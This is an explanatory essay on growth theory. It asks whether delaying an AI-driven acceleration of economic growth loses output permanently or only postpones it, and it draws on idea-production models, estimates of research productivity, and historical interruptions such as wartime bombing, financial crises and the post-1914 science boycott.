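# Does Delaying AI-Driven Economic Growth Lose Output for Good or Only Postpone It?

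## What a delay does to a growth path

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces per person. In rich countries it has been slow and fairly steady. Output per person in the United States, for example, grew by 1.89% a year between 1870 and 2006 (Groth 2014, *Lecture Notes in Economic Growth*). Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and some economists, expect AI to raise that rate several times over, because machines could take on much of the work people do, including research. Anyone who wants AI to arrive more slowly therefore has to consider how much output a delay would lose. Starting the faster growth a year late might leave the world permanently poorer than it would otherwise have been, or it might only mean reaching the same output a little later. Growth theory, which models why output rises over decades, offers more than one answer.

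The question has had practical importance since 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He says that AI could bring much faster economic growth and that pacing does not mean halting. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed speed limits in law, while still calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

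Even people who want a slowdown disagree about its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. But it is natural to estimate the cost of a one-year delay first, since the cost of longer delays mostly scales up from it.

### Levels, rates and dates

A *growth path* is output or consumption per person plotted over time. A *level effect* raises or lowers output by a fixed proportion and leaves its later growth rate unchanged. A *growth-rate effect* permanently changes how fast output grows, so the proportional gap from the original path keeps widening. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, treated this distinction as fundamental to thinking about policy.

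A temporary rise in growth is easy to mistake for a permanent one while it is happening. Mankiw gives the textbook example from the Solow model, the standard account of growth through the build-up of machines and buildings. A country that starts saving more grows faster for a while, but growth then returns to its earlier rate, leaving income at a higher level. The same mistake will be easy to make during an AI boom.

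The third term is *time shift*: the same growth path, reached a fixed time later. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, models a delay this way, by sliding the whole future curve to the right and filling the hole with a flat stretch. (His curve plots the value of human life at each moment, which is a broader thing than output, but the geometry is the same.)

### A year's delay, worked through

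Suppose output per person grows at 2% a year, and that on some date AI would permanently raise the rate to 10%. If output is 1 on that date and growth compounds continuously, output *t* years later is $e^{0.10t}$.

Now let the jump come a year late. The economy spends the first year growing at 2%, which takes it to $e^{0.02}$, and only then switches to 10%. From the end of that year on, its output is

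$$e^{0.02} \times e^{0.10(t-1)} = e^{0.10t - 0.08}.$$

Divide this by the undelayed path and *t* drops out. The ratio is $e^{-0.08}$, or about 0.923. The delayed world is 7.7% poorer after one year, after ten years and after fifty. (Compounding once a year gives 1.02/1.10, a shortfall of 7.3%. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

By the same formula, the delayed world reaches the output that the undelayed world had at time *t* 0.8 years later, whatever the value of *t*, because substituting *t* + 0.8 into the delayed path gives an exponent of 0.10*t*. The lag is shorter than the one-year delay because the economy still grew by 2% during that year, and an economy growing at 10% a year achieves that much growth in a fifth of a year.

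So "permanently 7.7% poorer" and "permanently 0.8 years behind" describe the same gap. When output grows 10% a year, 0.8 years of growth is about 8%. Ord notes that shifting any exponential path in time is the same as multiplying it by a constant. If the growth rate keeps rising, or falls as output nears a ceiling, a fixed lag no longer matches a fixed percentage.

The gap sounds very different when measured in output rather than in months, though. After thirty years, the undelayed world produces 20.1 times its starting output and the delayed world 18.5 times. The yearly shortfall is then about one and a half times the economy's output in the year the boom was due, and the delayed world is still nine and a half months behind. Advocates of speed will tend to quote the output and advocates of caution the months, and both figures are correct.

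For other growth rates, let *g*₀ be the old rate, *g*₁ the new one and *D* the length of the delay. Output ends up at $e^{-(g_1-g_0)D}$ times what it would have been without the delay, and the lag is $D(1-g_0/g_1)$. The lag never exceeds the delay, but the percentage loss approaches 100% as the new growth rate rises. If growth jumped to 30%, a one-year delay would leave output 24% lower, with a lag of only 0.93 years. A longer delay increases both. In the 10% case, a two-year delay leaves output 14.8% lower, with a lag of 1.6 years. If "many years" means ten, output would be 55% lower and the lag would be eight years.

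The 10% growth rate is an illustration, far from a consensus forecast. It is the low end of the 10–15% that Amodei has predicted for the United States, according to *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a Korea Times opinion article that calls such hopes an illusion. The starting rate of 2% is a safer assumption. The newsletter article *AI's phony war?* reports that official American forecasts for the next decade are just under 2% and that Goldman Sachs's forecast is just over.

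*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points, from a model by the research group Epoch AI. The model's lead author says he does not personally predict that much for the next ten years. In a 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public, reported in Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year, even assuming rapid AI progress. If growth jumps from 2% to 4% a year, delaying the jump by a year leaves later output 2% lower, which is equal to six months of growth at the faster rate.

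Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures is more prosperous. This problem seems to matter least for a pure time shift, where both worlds pass through the same technologies in the same order, so a lag in years is meaningful even if the percentage gap in GDP is not. It matters much more when comparing a world with advanced AI to one that never builds it.

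### Four slowdowns

People who argue about slowing AI often have different scenarios in mind. The table applies the same growth rates, 2% before AI and 10% after, to four of them. "Years behind" is how many years earlier the undelayed world had the same output.

| What happens | Output gap after 10 years | Output gap after 50 years | Years behind after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acceleration starts a year late | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.8 |
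| All growth stops for a year, and the acceleration follows | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1 |
| The acceleration starts on time, but growth is 9% for good instead of 10% | 9.5% | 39% | 5 |
| Nobody ever builds the technology, and growth stays at 2% | 55% | 98% | 40 |

Freezing all growth for a year comes closest to Ord's picture of a delay, which includes a flat stretch. A freeze reduces output more than a late start does because the economy also loses its ordinary 2% growth. A recession that wiped out that ordinary growth but didn't change the date of the AI jump would reduce output by only the 2%.

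A permanently slower growth rate causes a different kind of loss. After ten years, the gap is 9.5%, the same as for the one-year freeze, but after fifty it is four times as large and still widening. Ord describes a slow-down as stretching the path and a delay as sliding it. He counts choosing not to pursue a development that would have sped things up as a slow-down, which would include never building AI. During the first year, never building AI looks the same as delaying it by a year, since growth is 2% in both cases. The paths diverge when the delayed acceleration begins.

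The slowdown Amodei asks for is closest to the late start. A temporary slowdown amounts to a delay, because if AI research ran at half speed for two years and then returned to its old pace, it would end up one year behind. Similarly, Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that a temporary burst of progress can leave a civilisation a year ahead long after the burst is over. A legal speed limit produces a time shift if it lapses after two years, but a growth-rate effect if it holds growth down permanently. Within a decade, the loss from that effect could exceed the loss from the delay. In the example, this happens after eight years if growth is one percentage point lower.

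We therefore can't estimate the loss from delaying AI by looking at the loss from never having it. Amodei writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits. That describes the bottom row of the table, but his own proposal belongs in the top row. The top row applies only if the acceleration will come anyway, which Ord thinks is often true of major speed-ups. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only brought it forward. He is less sure about one-off inventions such as the phonetic alphabet. If a delay could lead to AI being abandoned permanently, the expected loss from the delay would include part of the loss in the bottom row.

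### When AI lifts output only once

The discussion so far has assumed that AI permanently raises the growth rate. Many economists expect a smaller effect. According to the Korea Times article, manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so even if AI doubled productivity in them, total output would rise by only 20%. Suppose that is AI's only effect, and growth then returns to 2%.

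Here, by contrast, a year's delay has no lasting effect on the level of output and leaves no lasting lag. If the 20% gain arrives all at once, the delayed world goes without it for one year, and then the two paths coincide. If it arrives gradually over ten years, the delayed world trails by about 1.8% for most of that time and catches up in the eleventh year. Ord describes the same case when he says that an improvement that would have come later anyway is only a temporary gain.

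An economy that catches up after a delay still does not recover the output it lost in the meantime. Either way, that loss is limited to roughly a fifth of one year's output. In the 2%-to-10% example, by contrast, the accumulated shortfall passes that amount within three years and keeps growing.

Some forecasts combine a lasting rise in the level of output with a lasting rise in its growth rate. In the most optimistic projection by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, as Cunningham summarises it, AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and permanently adds one percentage point to a baseline growth rate of 1.5%. If both effects start together and both start a year late, the delayed world first trails by about 2.6%. Once the 18% gain has fully arrived, the gap narrows to 1% and stays there, equal to a lag of about five months. The remaining gap comes from the delayed rise in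 the growth rate, since delaying a lasting rise in the level leaves no lasting difference.

Even a permanent rise in growth does not guarantee a permanent gap. The worked example has one because it assumes that both worlds grow at exactly 10% once the boom begins, so the delayed world cannot catch up. If the discoveries missed during the lost year are still available, and easier to make than the ones beyond them, the delayed world might grow faster than 10% for a while. Ord's lasting one-year lead also requires every kind of progress to move together, and he expects that if only a few fields were advanced, the rest would hold them back. By extension, though Ord does not claim this, a delay confined to AI might be partly made up, as the sciences and industries that kept moving helped AI progress.

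In growth theory, a year's delay can have three outcomes. The gap between the delayed and undelayed paths may persist, as in the worked example, with output lower by a fixed proportion at every later date. The gap may close, so that only the output missed in the meantime is lost. Or both paths may eventually reach the highest output that physics and technology allow, in which case the lasting loss is any physical resources that ran down or became unreachable during the delay. Which outcome occurs depends on what drives growth, and in particular on what happens to the ideas that nobody looked for during the missing year.

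## Whether a pause in research is made up

Economists usually describe the search for ideas with an equation, the *idea production function*:

$$\text{new ideas per year} = \delta \times R^{\lambda} \times A^{\phi}$$

*A* is the stock of ideas, meaning everything people have worked out about how to produce things. *R* is research effort, which economists often measure by the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) is a general measure of research productivity. What happens after a pause depends mostly on the two exponents, λ and φ.

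The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas a year. If it is 0.5, they find only 41% more, because some of them are working on things their colleagues would have found anyway.

The exponent φ (phi) is the returns to existing knowledge: how strongly the stock of past ideas helps or hinders finding new ones. Past discoveries make researchers more productive when φ is above zero and get in their way when it is below zero, as Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains. But growth is proportional, so the value that matters for growth is 1. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas:

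$$g = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi-1}$$

If φ is 1, *A* drops out, and a given research effort produces the same growth rate forever. If φ is below 1, the same effort produces ever slower growth as ideas accumulate. In this sense, ideas get harder to find. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 1. Once the stock of ideas has quadrupled, each researcher finds twice as many ideas a year as before, but maintaining the original growth rate takes twice as many researchers.

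Ideas raise everyone's output because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones gives the example of a spreadsheet program, which a million workers can use once someone has written it. In the simplest version of the theory, output per person is proportional to the stock of ideas, *A*, so 2% fewer ideas means 2% less output per person.

### One lost year

Suppose all research stops for a year and then starts again, with as many researchers as there would have been without the pause.

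In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ is 1, so the growth rate depends only on research effort. Once research resumes, the delayed world grows as fast as the undelayed one but never catches up. If ideas had been growing at 2% a year, a one-year pause leaves output 2% lower at every later date, and the delayed world is always a year behind.

In Charles Jones's 1995 model, φ is below 1 and research effort keeps growing. When the pause ends, the delayed world has fewer ideas than the undelayed one but the same number of researchers. Its stock of ideas therefore grows at a faster percentage rate, and the delayed world starts to catch up.

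The speed of this catching up follows from the equation. Rearranging it and adding up over time gives

$$A^{1-\phi} = (1-\phi)\,\delta \times \left(\text{the sum of } R^{\lambda} \text{ over all past years}\right).$$

So the stock of ideas depends on the total of all research ever done, and a pause removes one year from that total. If research effort has long grown at 4% a year and λ is 1, the total equals 25 years of research at the current rate, and the missing year is about 4% of it. The total doubles in about 17 years. The missing year is then only 2% of it, and the gap in output has halved. If effort grows at 1% a year, the total equals a hundred years of current research and takes 69 years to double. In general, if *n* is the growth rate of research effort, the proportional gap *t* years after the pause is close to

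$$g \times e^{-\lambda n t}.$$

The shortfall in output starts at one year's growth, as in Romer's model, then fades at a rate of λ*n* a year. The table shows the shortfall for economies where ideas would have grown at 2% a year without the pause.

| Years after the pause ends | φ = 1, constant effort | φ = −1, effort grows 4% a year | φ = 0.5, effort grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
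| 10 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 25 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.04% | 0.7% |

After a century, the gap in the middle column is negligible, but over a third of the gap in the last column remains, which for most practical purposes is a lasting loss.

The gap can shrink as a percentage while growing in dollars. If φ is 0.5, the missing ideas would have helped people find others, so the number of missing ideas keeps rising, though more slowly than the total stock of ideas. If φ is 0, the number of missing ideas never changes. The delayed world recovers some of what it missed only when φ is below zero, because the easy discoveries that nobody made during the pause are still there for the next researchers.

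The gap fades at a rate of (1 − φ) times the current growth rate of ideas, whether or not growth is steady. When growth is steady, this rate equals λ*n*. Romer's case is the limit as φ approaches 1 and the rate falls to zero. If φ is 0.95 and ideas grow at 2% a year, the gap fades by 0.1% a year, too slowly for anyone to detect.

Permanently cutting research in half would also permanently lower the growth rate in Romer's model, whereas in Jones's model, with φ at −2 and λ at 1, it would leave output about 21% lower without changing the long-run growth rate. A legal limit on AI research would therefore do much less damage in Jones's model than in Romer's, unless it held down the growth of research effort and not just its level.

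### What the catching up depends on

The delayed world catches up because population, schooling and research budgets keep growing during the pause, so research resumes with more researchers than it had when it stopped. If that growth paused too, research would resume with the same number of people as a year earlier, and every later discovery would come a year late. The gap would then be permanent even with φ far below 1.

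Real pauses probably fall somewhere in between. A year without research need not reduce the number of people who could do it, but fewer students may train for it. It also makes the economy poorer, which shrinks research budgets if they are a share of output. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models this effect of output on research. More knowledge may make the next discovery harder, but it also raises output, which funds more research. If output rises in proportion to knowledge, and a 1% rise in research spending yields 0.5% more new ideas, a φ of −2 behaves roughly like −1.5, so the gap still closes, but more slowly.

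In the same model, a strongly negative φ can produce cycles. If knowledge falls below its normal path, discoveries become so much easier that the economy overshoots and then swings back. A pause could then leave the world briefly ahead of where it would have been without one. But these cycles require a special form of the equation, and Le Van and colleagues call the parameter values behind their most complex dynamics a theoretical stress test rather than an estimate.

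Another way to make up a lost year of research is to increase effort afterwards. If λ is 1, doubling research effort for a year recovers the whole loss. If λ is 0.5, it recovers only about 41%, because much of the extra work is duplicated. A low λ also means that slowing research down loses less than stopping it. Running research at half effort for two years loses a full year of research when λ is 1, but only about seven months when λ is 0.5.

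### How hard ideas are to find

The best-known evidence that φ is below 1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They measure research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity would stay constant if φ and λ were both 1, but they found it falling sharply in every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

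The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. The doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, while chip density grew at about 35% a year throughout. An 18-fold rise over four to five decades means that research effort grew by 6 or 7% a year. Dividing that by 35% gives about 0.2 for 1 − φ, so φ is about 0.8.

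Economists measure ideas across the whole American economy by *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. TFP growth has been stable or declining while research effort has grown enormously. Jones puts 1 − φ at roughly 3 if λ is 1, so φ is about −2. On that estimate, even a fixed absolute gain in productivity is getting harder to achieve.

The two values of φ lead to similar rates of catching up, even though they are far apart. For Moore's law, a year's pause would lower chip density by about 30% at first, and the gap would halve in about ten years. For the whole economy, with research effort growing at 4% a year, the initial loss would be about 1.3% and would halve in 17 years. How fast the gap closes depends on λ and the growth of research effort, while φ mainly determines how much growth that effort produces.

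λ is harder to pin down. When research effort and ideas both grow steadily, dividing the growth rate of ideas by that of effort gives only λ/(1 − φ), which *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes as the returns to research effort. For the American economy, this ratio is about one third, which fits a λ of 1 with a φ of −2, a λ of 0.5 with a φ of −0.5, or a λ of one third with a φ of 0. If effort grows at 4% a year, the half-life of the gap is 17 years in the first case, 35 in the second and 52 in the third. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore better at showing that a pause is eventually made up than at showing how soon.

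Older statistical studies don't settle it either. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85, which would give half-lives from 173 years down to 20 if effort grows 4% a year. It also collects estimates of φ from 0.02 to 1.44. If φ is above 1, a gap would widen after the pause instead of closing. But much of this literature measures ideas by counting patents, which is a poor measure, so the very high estimates of φ deserve less weight than the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured directly.

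People disagree about how to interpret that fall. A writer at the blog Nintil points out that Intel dominates the results for Moore's law when it is included, and asks whether some companies got worse at research. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares science to a car that is running badly. The cause may be a rougher road or a worn engine, and the driver can't tell which from the drop in performance alone.

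The effect of a pause depends on why researchers have become less productive. If the reason is that the easiest ideas have already been found, a pause leaves the easiest of the remaining ideas for later researchers, who then benefit from them. If the reason is that funding rules or institutions have deteriorated, δ has been falling over time and φ could still be 1. If φ is 1, a year's pause would not save any easier ideas for later, and the loss would be permanent. Rising research effort and flat growth are consistent with both explanations.

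### The case for a permanent loss

Some economists keep φ at 1 and explain the same graph differently. In their *fully endogenous* models, also known as Schumpeterian, a larger population brings a larger variety of products, and researchers must spread out across them. Growth then depends on the share of resources a society puts into research rather than the total number of researchers. In these models, as in Romer's original, a temporary pause in research leaves output permanently lower.

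Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, argue that American history fits Schumpeterian theory better. Since 1953, the growth rate of the number of research scientists and engineers had fallen by more than two-thirds, but TFP growth had not dropped dramatically. If φ were far below 1, productivity growth should have fallen too. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of American output from 1957 to 2000, which meets the condition for steady growth in Schumpeterian theory. They also found that Jones's type of model repeatedly predicted a productivity slowdown that had not happened.

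This is a serious problem for a φ of −2. At that value, the economy should adjust to slower growth in research within a few decades, and Ha and Howitt had about five decades of data. Jones has a partial reply. He calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950, with more than 80% coming from better education, a better allocation of workers and a rising share of people in research. These sources can't increase forever, but they can keep growth above its long-run rate for a long time. That explains why growth has been higher than population growth would support, though it is less clear that it explains why growth held steady while the expansion of research slowed.

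More recent evidence favours Jones. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 studies that tested the two theories against each other. He found much support for the Schumpeterian side, but also faults in every study, such as measuring knowledge by patents or using statistical methods that can find relationships between trending series where none exist. His own tests, on the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, used TFP instead of patents and strongly supported a φ below 1. These tests don't settle the question, because they are one author's work and 35 years is a short period for studying a process with a half-life of 17 years or more.

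The two theories may both be partly right. Cozzi (2021), in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?*, combines them and shows that Jones's mechanism determines long-run growth whenever growth would be impossible without it. He doesn't consider a pause, but his equations imply that the gap would still close in that case. If the two mechanisms had equal weight and growth depended on their product, the gap would have a half-life of 35 years instead of 17. If growth could continue without Jones's mechanism and population grew slowly, part of the gap could last forever.

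A φ below 1 seems more likely than a φ of 1, so the gap will probably close eventually. But closing even half of it could easily take most of a century. If research effort grew only as fast as a slowly growing population, at 1% a year or less, the half-life would be at least 69 years, and the gap would close even more slowly if research effort fell.

### What a year of research is worth

A well-known calculation of the value of research uses a one-year pause as a thought experiment. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, first circulated it in 2020. (This is Benjamin Jones, not Charles.) They begin by imagining that all innovation stops forever, so that growth stops too. Dividing the lost output by the money saved on research gives

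$$\frac{g/r}{x/y},$$

where *g* is the growth rate, *r* is the discount rate and *x*/*y* is the share of output spent on research. With growth of 1.8% and research spending of 2.7% of output, a discount rate of 5% gives about $13 of benefits for each dollar spent.

They then imagine that innovation stops for a single year and get the same formula. They assume that after the pause, researchers carry out the same projects they would have done anyway, each a year late. This assumption guarantees that the economy reaches every level of productivity a year late and that the gap never closes. But if the number of researchers keeps growing during the pause, the larger group can do more than the next project on the list when work resumes.

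So the two experiments agree only if a year's loss is permanent. The value of all research, forever, doesn't depend on φ, since there would be no growth without research, but the value of one year's research does, because later researchers may make the discoveries that a pause prevented. If the gain from a year's research fades at 4% a year, its present value in the simple formula falls from *g*/*r* to *g*/(*r* + 0.04), and the return falls from about $13 to about $7. Research still looks like an excellent investment, but multiplying the average return by one year's budget would overstate the loss from a pause by almost a factor of two.

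Matt Clancy makes the same assumption of permanence in an estimate that has become part of the debate over AI. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), he puts the value to the United States of growing at 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, and then returning to 2%, at about $1.2 trillion.

American output is about $90,000 per person a year, so 0.1% of it is $90. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years. Ninety dollars a year for 25 years, across 340 million people, comes to $765 billion in income.

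For the health part, Clancy notes that American life expectancy has long risen by about 0.1 years each year. A year of 5% faster medical progress would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. He values a year of life at $282,000, the bottom of a range the US Department of Health and Human Services uses. At that value, the extra time is worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion in total.

Clancy compares the country to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. This is right if φ is 1. If φ is below 1, further progress gets harder the more a country has already made, so a country that is ahead slows down first and its lead shrinks.

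If the extra $90 fades at 4% a year, the rate for a λ of 1 and research effort growing at 4%, the income part of Clancy's estimate over 25 years falls by 37%, from $765 billion to about $480 billion. If it fades at 1%, the income part is about $680 billion. Clancy holds the gain at $90, although 0.1% of a growing income would also grow. With 2% income growth, the permanent gain is worth about $990 billion and the gain that fades at 4% is worth about $600 billion, so the fade still removes about two fifths.

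The health part would shrink more, because someone who is 40 now and lives to 80 depends mostly on the medicine available decades from now, when most of the lead would have disappeared. If the lead fades by 4% a year, only about a fifth of it is left after 40 years, so this person would gain less than half a day. But valuing a year of life at $1.5 million, the top of the government's range, would multiply the health part by more than five, to about $2.5 trillion, so the choice of value matters at least as much as the fade.

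Clancy calls all this a rough calculation and also built a fuller model that allows for discounting, population change and people not yet born. With its default settings, the model also gives $1.2 trillion. It projects two paths over 300 years and measures the gain as the cash that would make people equally well off today, according to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026). Whether the gain lasts matters much more over such a long period. If the discount rate is two percentage points above income growth, a permanent gain is worth 50 times its first-year value, but one that fades at 4% a year is worth about 17 times.

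In June 2026, Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, used Clancy's argument to argue against pausing AI. Max Nadeau, who works on AI safety, replied that the gain isn't permanent. He cited Toby Ord, but Ord's argument is about whether progress also brings forward the end of humanity, which is a separate reason from ideas getting harder to find.

Nadeau's objection is probably correct, but it doesn't make the cost small. Even if the gap closes by 4% a year, more than 60% of Clancy's income figure remains, because the gap hasn't closed very far for most of the 25 years. The objection is much stronger against claims about later centuries. Clancy's estimate isn't enough to support Krier's argument, because it values a small change in ordinary growth and doesn't measure how much growth a pause in AI would prevent.

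If growth were to jump from 2% to 10%, a year's delay would leave output 7.7% lower, a loss 77 times as large as Clancy's 0.1%. The income part would be about $59 trillion by his method, nearly two years of American output, or about $37 trillion with a 4% fade. But there is little reason to expect a 4% fade in such an economy, because machines would be doing much of the research, so delaying them would delay research effort too.

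## What past interruptions of growth and research show

Nobody has stopped research everywhere for a year, so there is no direct test of the equations in the last section. But wars, financial crises and political decisions have set particular countries and sciences back several years, and economists have measured how much of the loss each one made up. Some recovered fully and others hardly at all, partly because they had lost different things.

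### Machines and ideas

In the Solow model, output depends on workers, technology and capital, meaning machines, buildings and roads. If a war destroys capital but not technology, each surviving machine has more workers to use it, so it produces more. The smaller stock of capital also loses less to wear and tear each year. If the country keeps saving the same share of its income, its capital grows unusually fast until the economy is back on its old path.

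Suppose capital earns a third of national income, and that wear and tear, population growth and technical progress add up to 6% a year. Losing a fifth of the capital stock then lowers output by about 7%. The gap shrinks by two thirds of 6%, or 4%, a year, so it halves in about 17 years.

Lost knowledge is different because the Solow model takes technology as given and has no mechanism that returns it to an earlier path. If technology falls 2% behind permanently, output is 1.3% lower at first and eventually 2% lower, because a poorer economy builds up less capital. Technology can recover only through research, and only if φ is below 1 and research effort keeps growing.

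By coincidence, 17 years is also the half-life of a gap in ideas when λ is 1 and research effort grows at 4% a year. Nobody could tell from output alone whether an economy recovering at that speed was rebuilding machines or making up missed discoveries.

West Germany and Japan are the usual examples of rebuilding. Bombing had destroyed many of their factories, but their engineers still knew how to run factories, and both economies grew much faster than the American one for about 25 years after the Second World War. Rebuilding can't fully explain this growth, because replacing lost capital would only have returned Japan to its old path, and it ended up far closer to American incomes than it had been before the war. Japan was also adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

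### Bombed cities and bombed laboratories

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, measured the recovery of 303 Japanese cities. They compared the change in each city's share of the national population during the war, from 1940 to 1947, with the change afterwards. To isolate the effect of bombing, they used only the part of the wartime change that could be predicted from deaths and destroyed buildings.

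If the damage had been permanent, the coefficient linking cities' wartime change to their later growth would have been zero. A coefficient of −1 would have meant full recovery by the end of the period. The estimate for 1960 was −1.05. When Davis and Weinstein allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, they found that cities had made up about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

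Government reconstruction spending explained little of this recovery, accounting for less than one percentage point of the hardest-hit cities' growth, which ranged from 55% to 96%. Returning refugees explain more, because the bombing had driven out far more people than it killed. But they can't explain why Hiroshima also returned to its pre-war trend, though more slowly, after the atomic bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of its population. In later work on 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that bombed cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before.

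This is impressive, but it is evidence only about each city's share of the country. If the war had set all of Japan back ten years, every city could have regained its old share while the country remained ten years behind. This method therefore can't detect the loss from a worldwide delay.

Recovery also depended on what came after the bombing. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, while East German cities followed a different pattern.

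The contrast between capital and knowledge also appears within science. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the wartime bombing affected German research. A 10% loss of scientists reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not last. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, note that laboratories can easily buy basic equipment again, so Waldinger's result may understate how hard specialised instruments are to replace.

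A delay to AI need not destroy equipment or research teams. If teams stay together and work on something else for a year, the delay does less damage than even the loss of equipment did. If they break up and their members leave the field, the dismissals are a better comparison.

### Crises that left output lower

Evidence from whole economies is less encouraging. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) studied a large set of rich, emerging, developing and formerly communist countries and found that output losses from financial crises and some political crises were highly persistent. Output partly rebounded after civil wars but showed no significant rebound after financial crises.

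The civil-war result is shaky, although it seems to fit the Solow model, since wars destroy capital and countries can rebuild it. Mueller argues in a published comment, also titled *Growth Dynamics*, that Cerra and Saxena's way of coding civil wars misrepresented their impact. With the coding corrected, the average civil war lowers output by 18%, more than any of the other crises Cerra and Saxena studied.

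In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, Teulings and Zubanov raise a broader objection to a standard way of estimating a crisis's effect on output over time. It relies on a statistical model of how output moves from year to year, and they show that small errors in that model can greatly change the result. Measuring output directly at each interval after the crisis avoids this problem but introduces a different bias, for which they propose a correction. The exact size and duration of the losses are therefore uncertain, but this uncertainty is not evidence that countries recovered the lost output.

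Measuring lost output against the pre-crisis trend may also overstate the loss. Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence of over-optimism about growth before financial crises. If a boom was never going to last, the country would not have produced some of the output it seems to have lost, even without a crisis.

Recovery can mean regaining the pre-crisis level of income or returning to the pre-crisis growth path. Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, examined 100 banking crises and found that income per person took about eight years, on average, to regain its pre-crisis level. A country that would otherwise have grown at 2% a year is then still about 15% below its old path, or eight years behind it.

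The 2008 crisis comes closest of these cases to a worldwide shock. Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019), in *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, found that losses persisted even in countries without a banking crisis of their own, and that weak investment was an important reason. Cerra and Saxena go further, claiming that all types of recessions cause permanent losses. An economist who quotes them in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* thinks the lasting damage from 2007–2009 was much smaller than he had feared, but much bigger than zero.

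Ten years is too short to show that a loss is permanent. The data are noisy, so over a decade a gap that closes at 4% a year would look much like one that never closes.

The 2008 financial crisis didn't erase knowledge of how to make things either. The losses came through finance and investment, so they are weak evidence about whether later researchers make up missed discoveries. They do suggest that the way a delay happens could matter as much as its length. A sudden ban that bankrupted AI companies and the banks that had lent to them could cause a lasting loss of output, even if researchers later made all the missed discoveries. A slowdown that companies could plan for would be less likely to cause such a loss.

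### A science cut in two

The best-measured interruption of research is the split between Allied and German-led science that began with the war in 1914. Allied scientists prolonged it with a boycott of their former enemies that officially ended in June 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used library stamps at Harvard to measure how long journals took to arrive. Before the war, a German chemistry journal arrived 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The share of scientists' references that went to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%.

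To measure the effect on research, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the other side's best work with scientists who had relied on their own country's. Before the war, 32% of the leading research that American biochemists cited came from the enemy side, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. If that shortfall lasted for the sixteen years to 1930, it would total more than five years' worth of papers.

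The ordinary disruption of war doesn't seem to explain the difference, which remains when Iaria and colleagues control for war deaths and when they leave out chemists, the scientists most involved in weapons work. Cut-off scientists also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents, and the most productive scientists lost the most.

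Scientists who had relied on enemy research had not regained their relative productivity by 1930, although the boycott had ended and journals were arriving almost as fast as before the war. They were still falling further behind each year, which looks worse than a one-off loss. However, the sample includes only scientists who already had university posts by 1914. Younger scientists, who trained after the journals came back, may have made up some of the loss.

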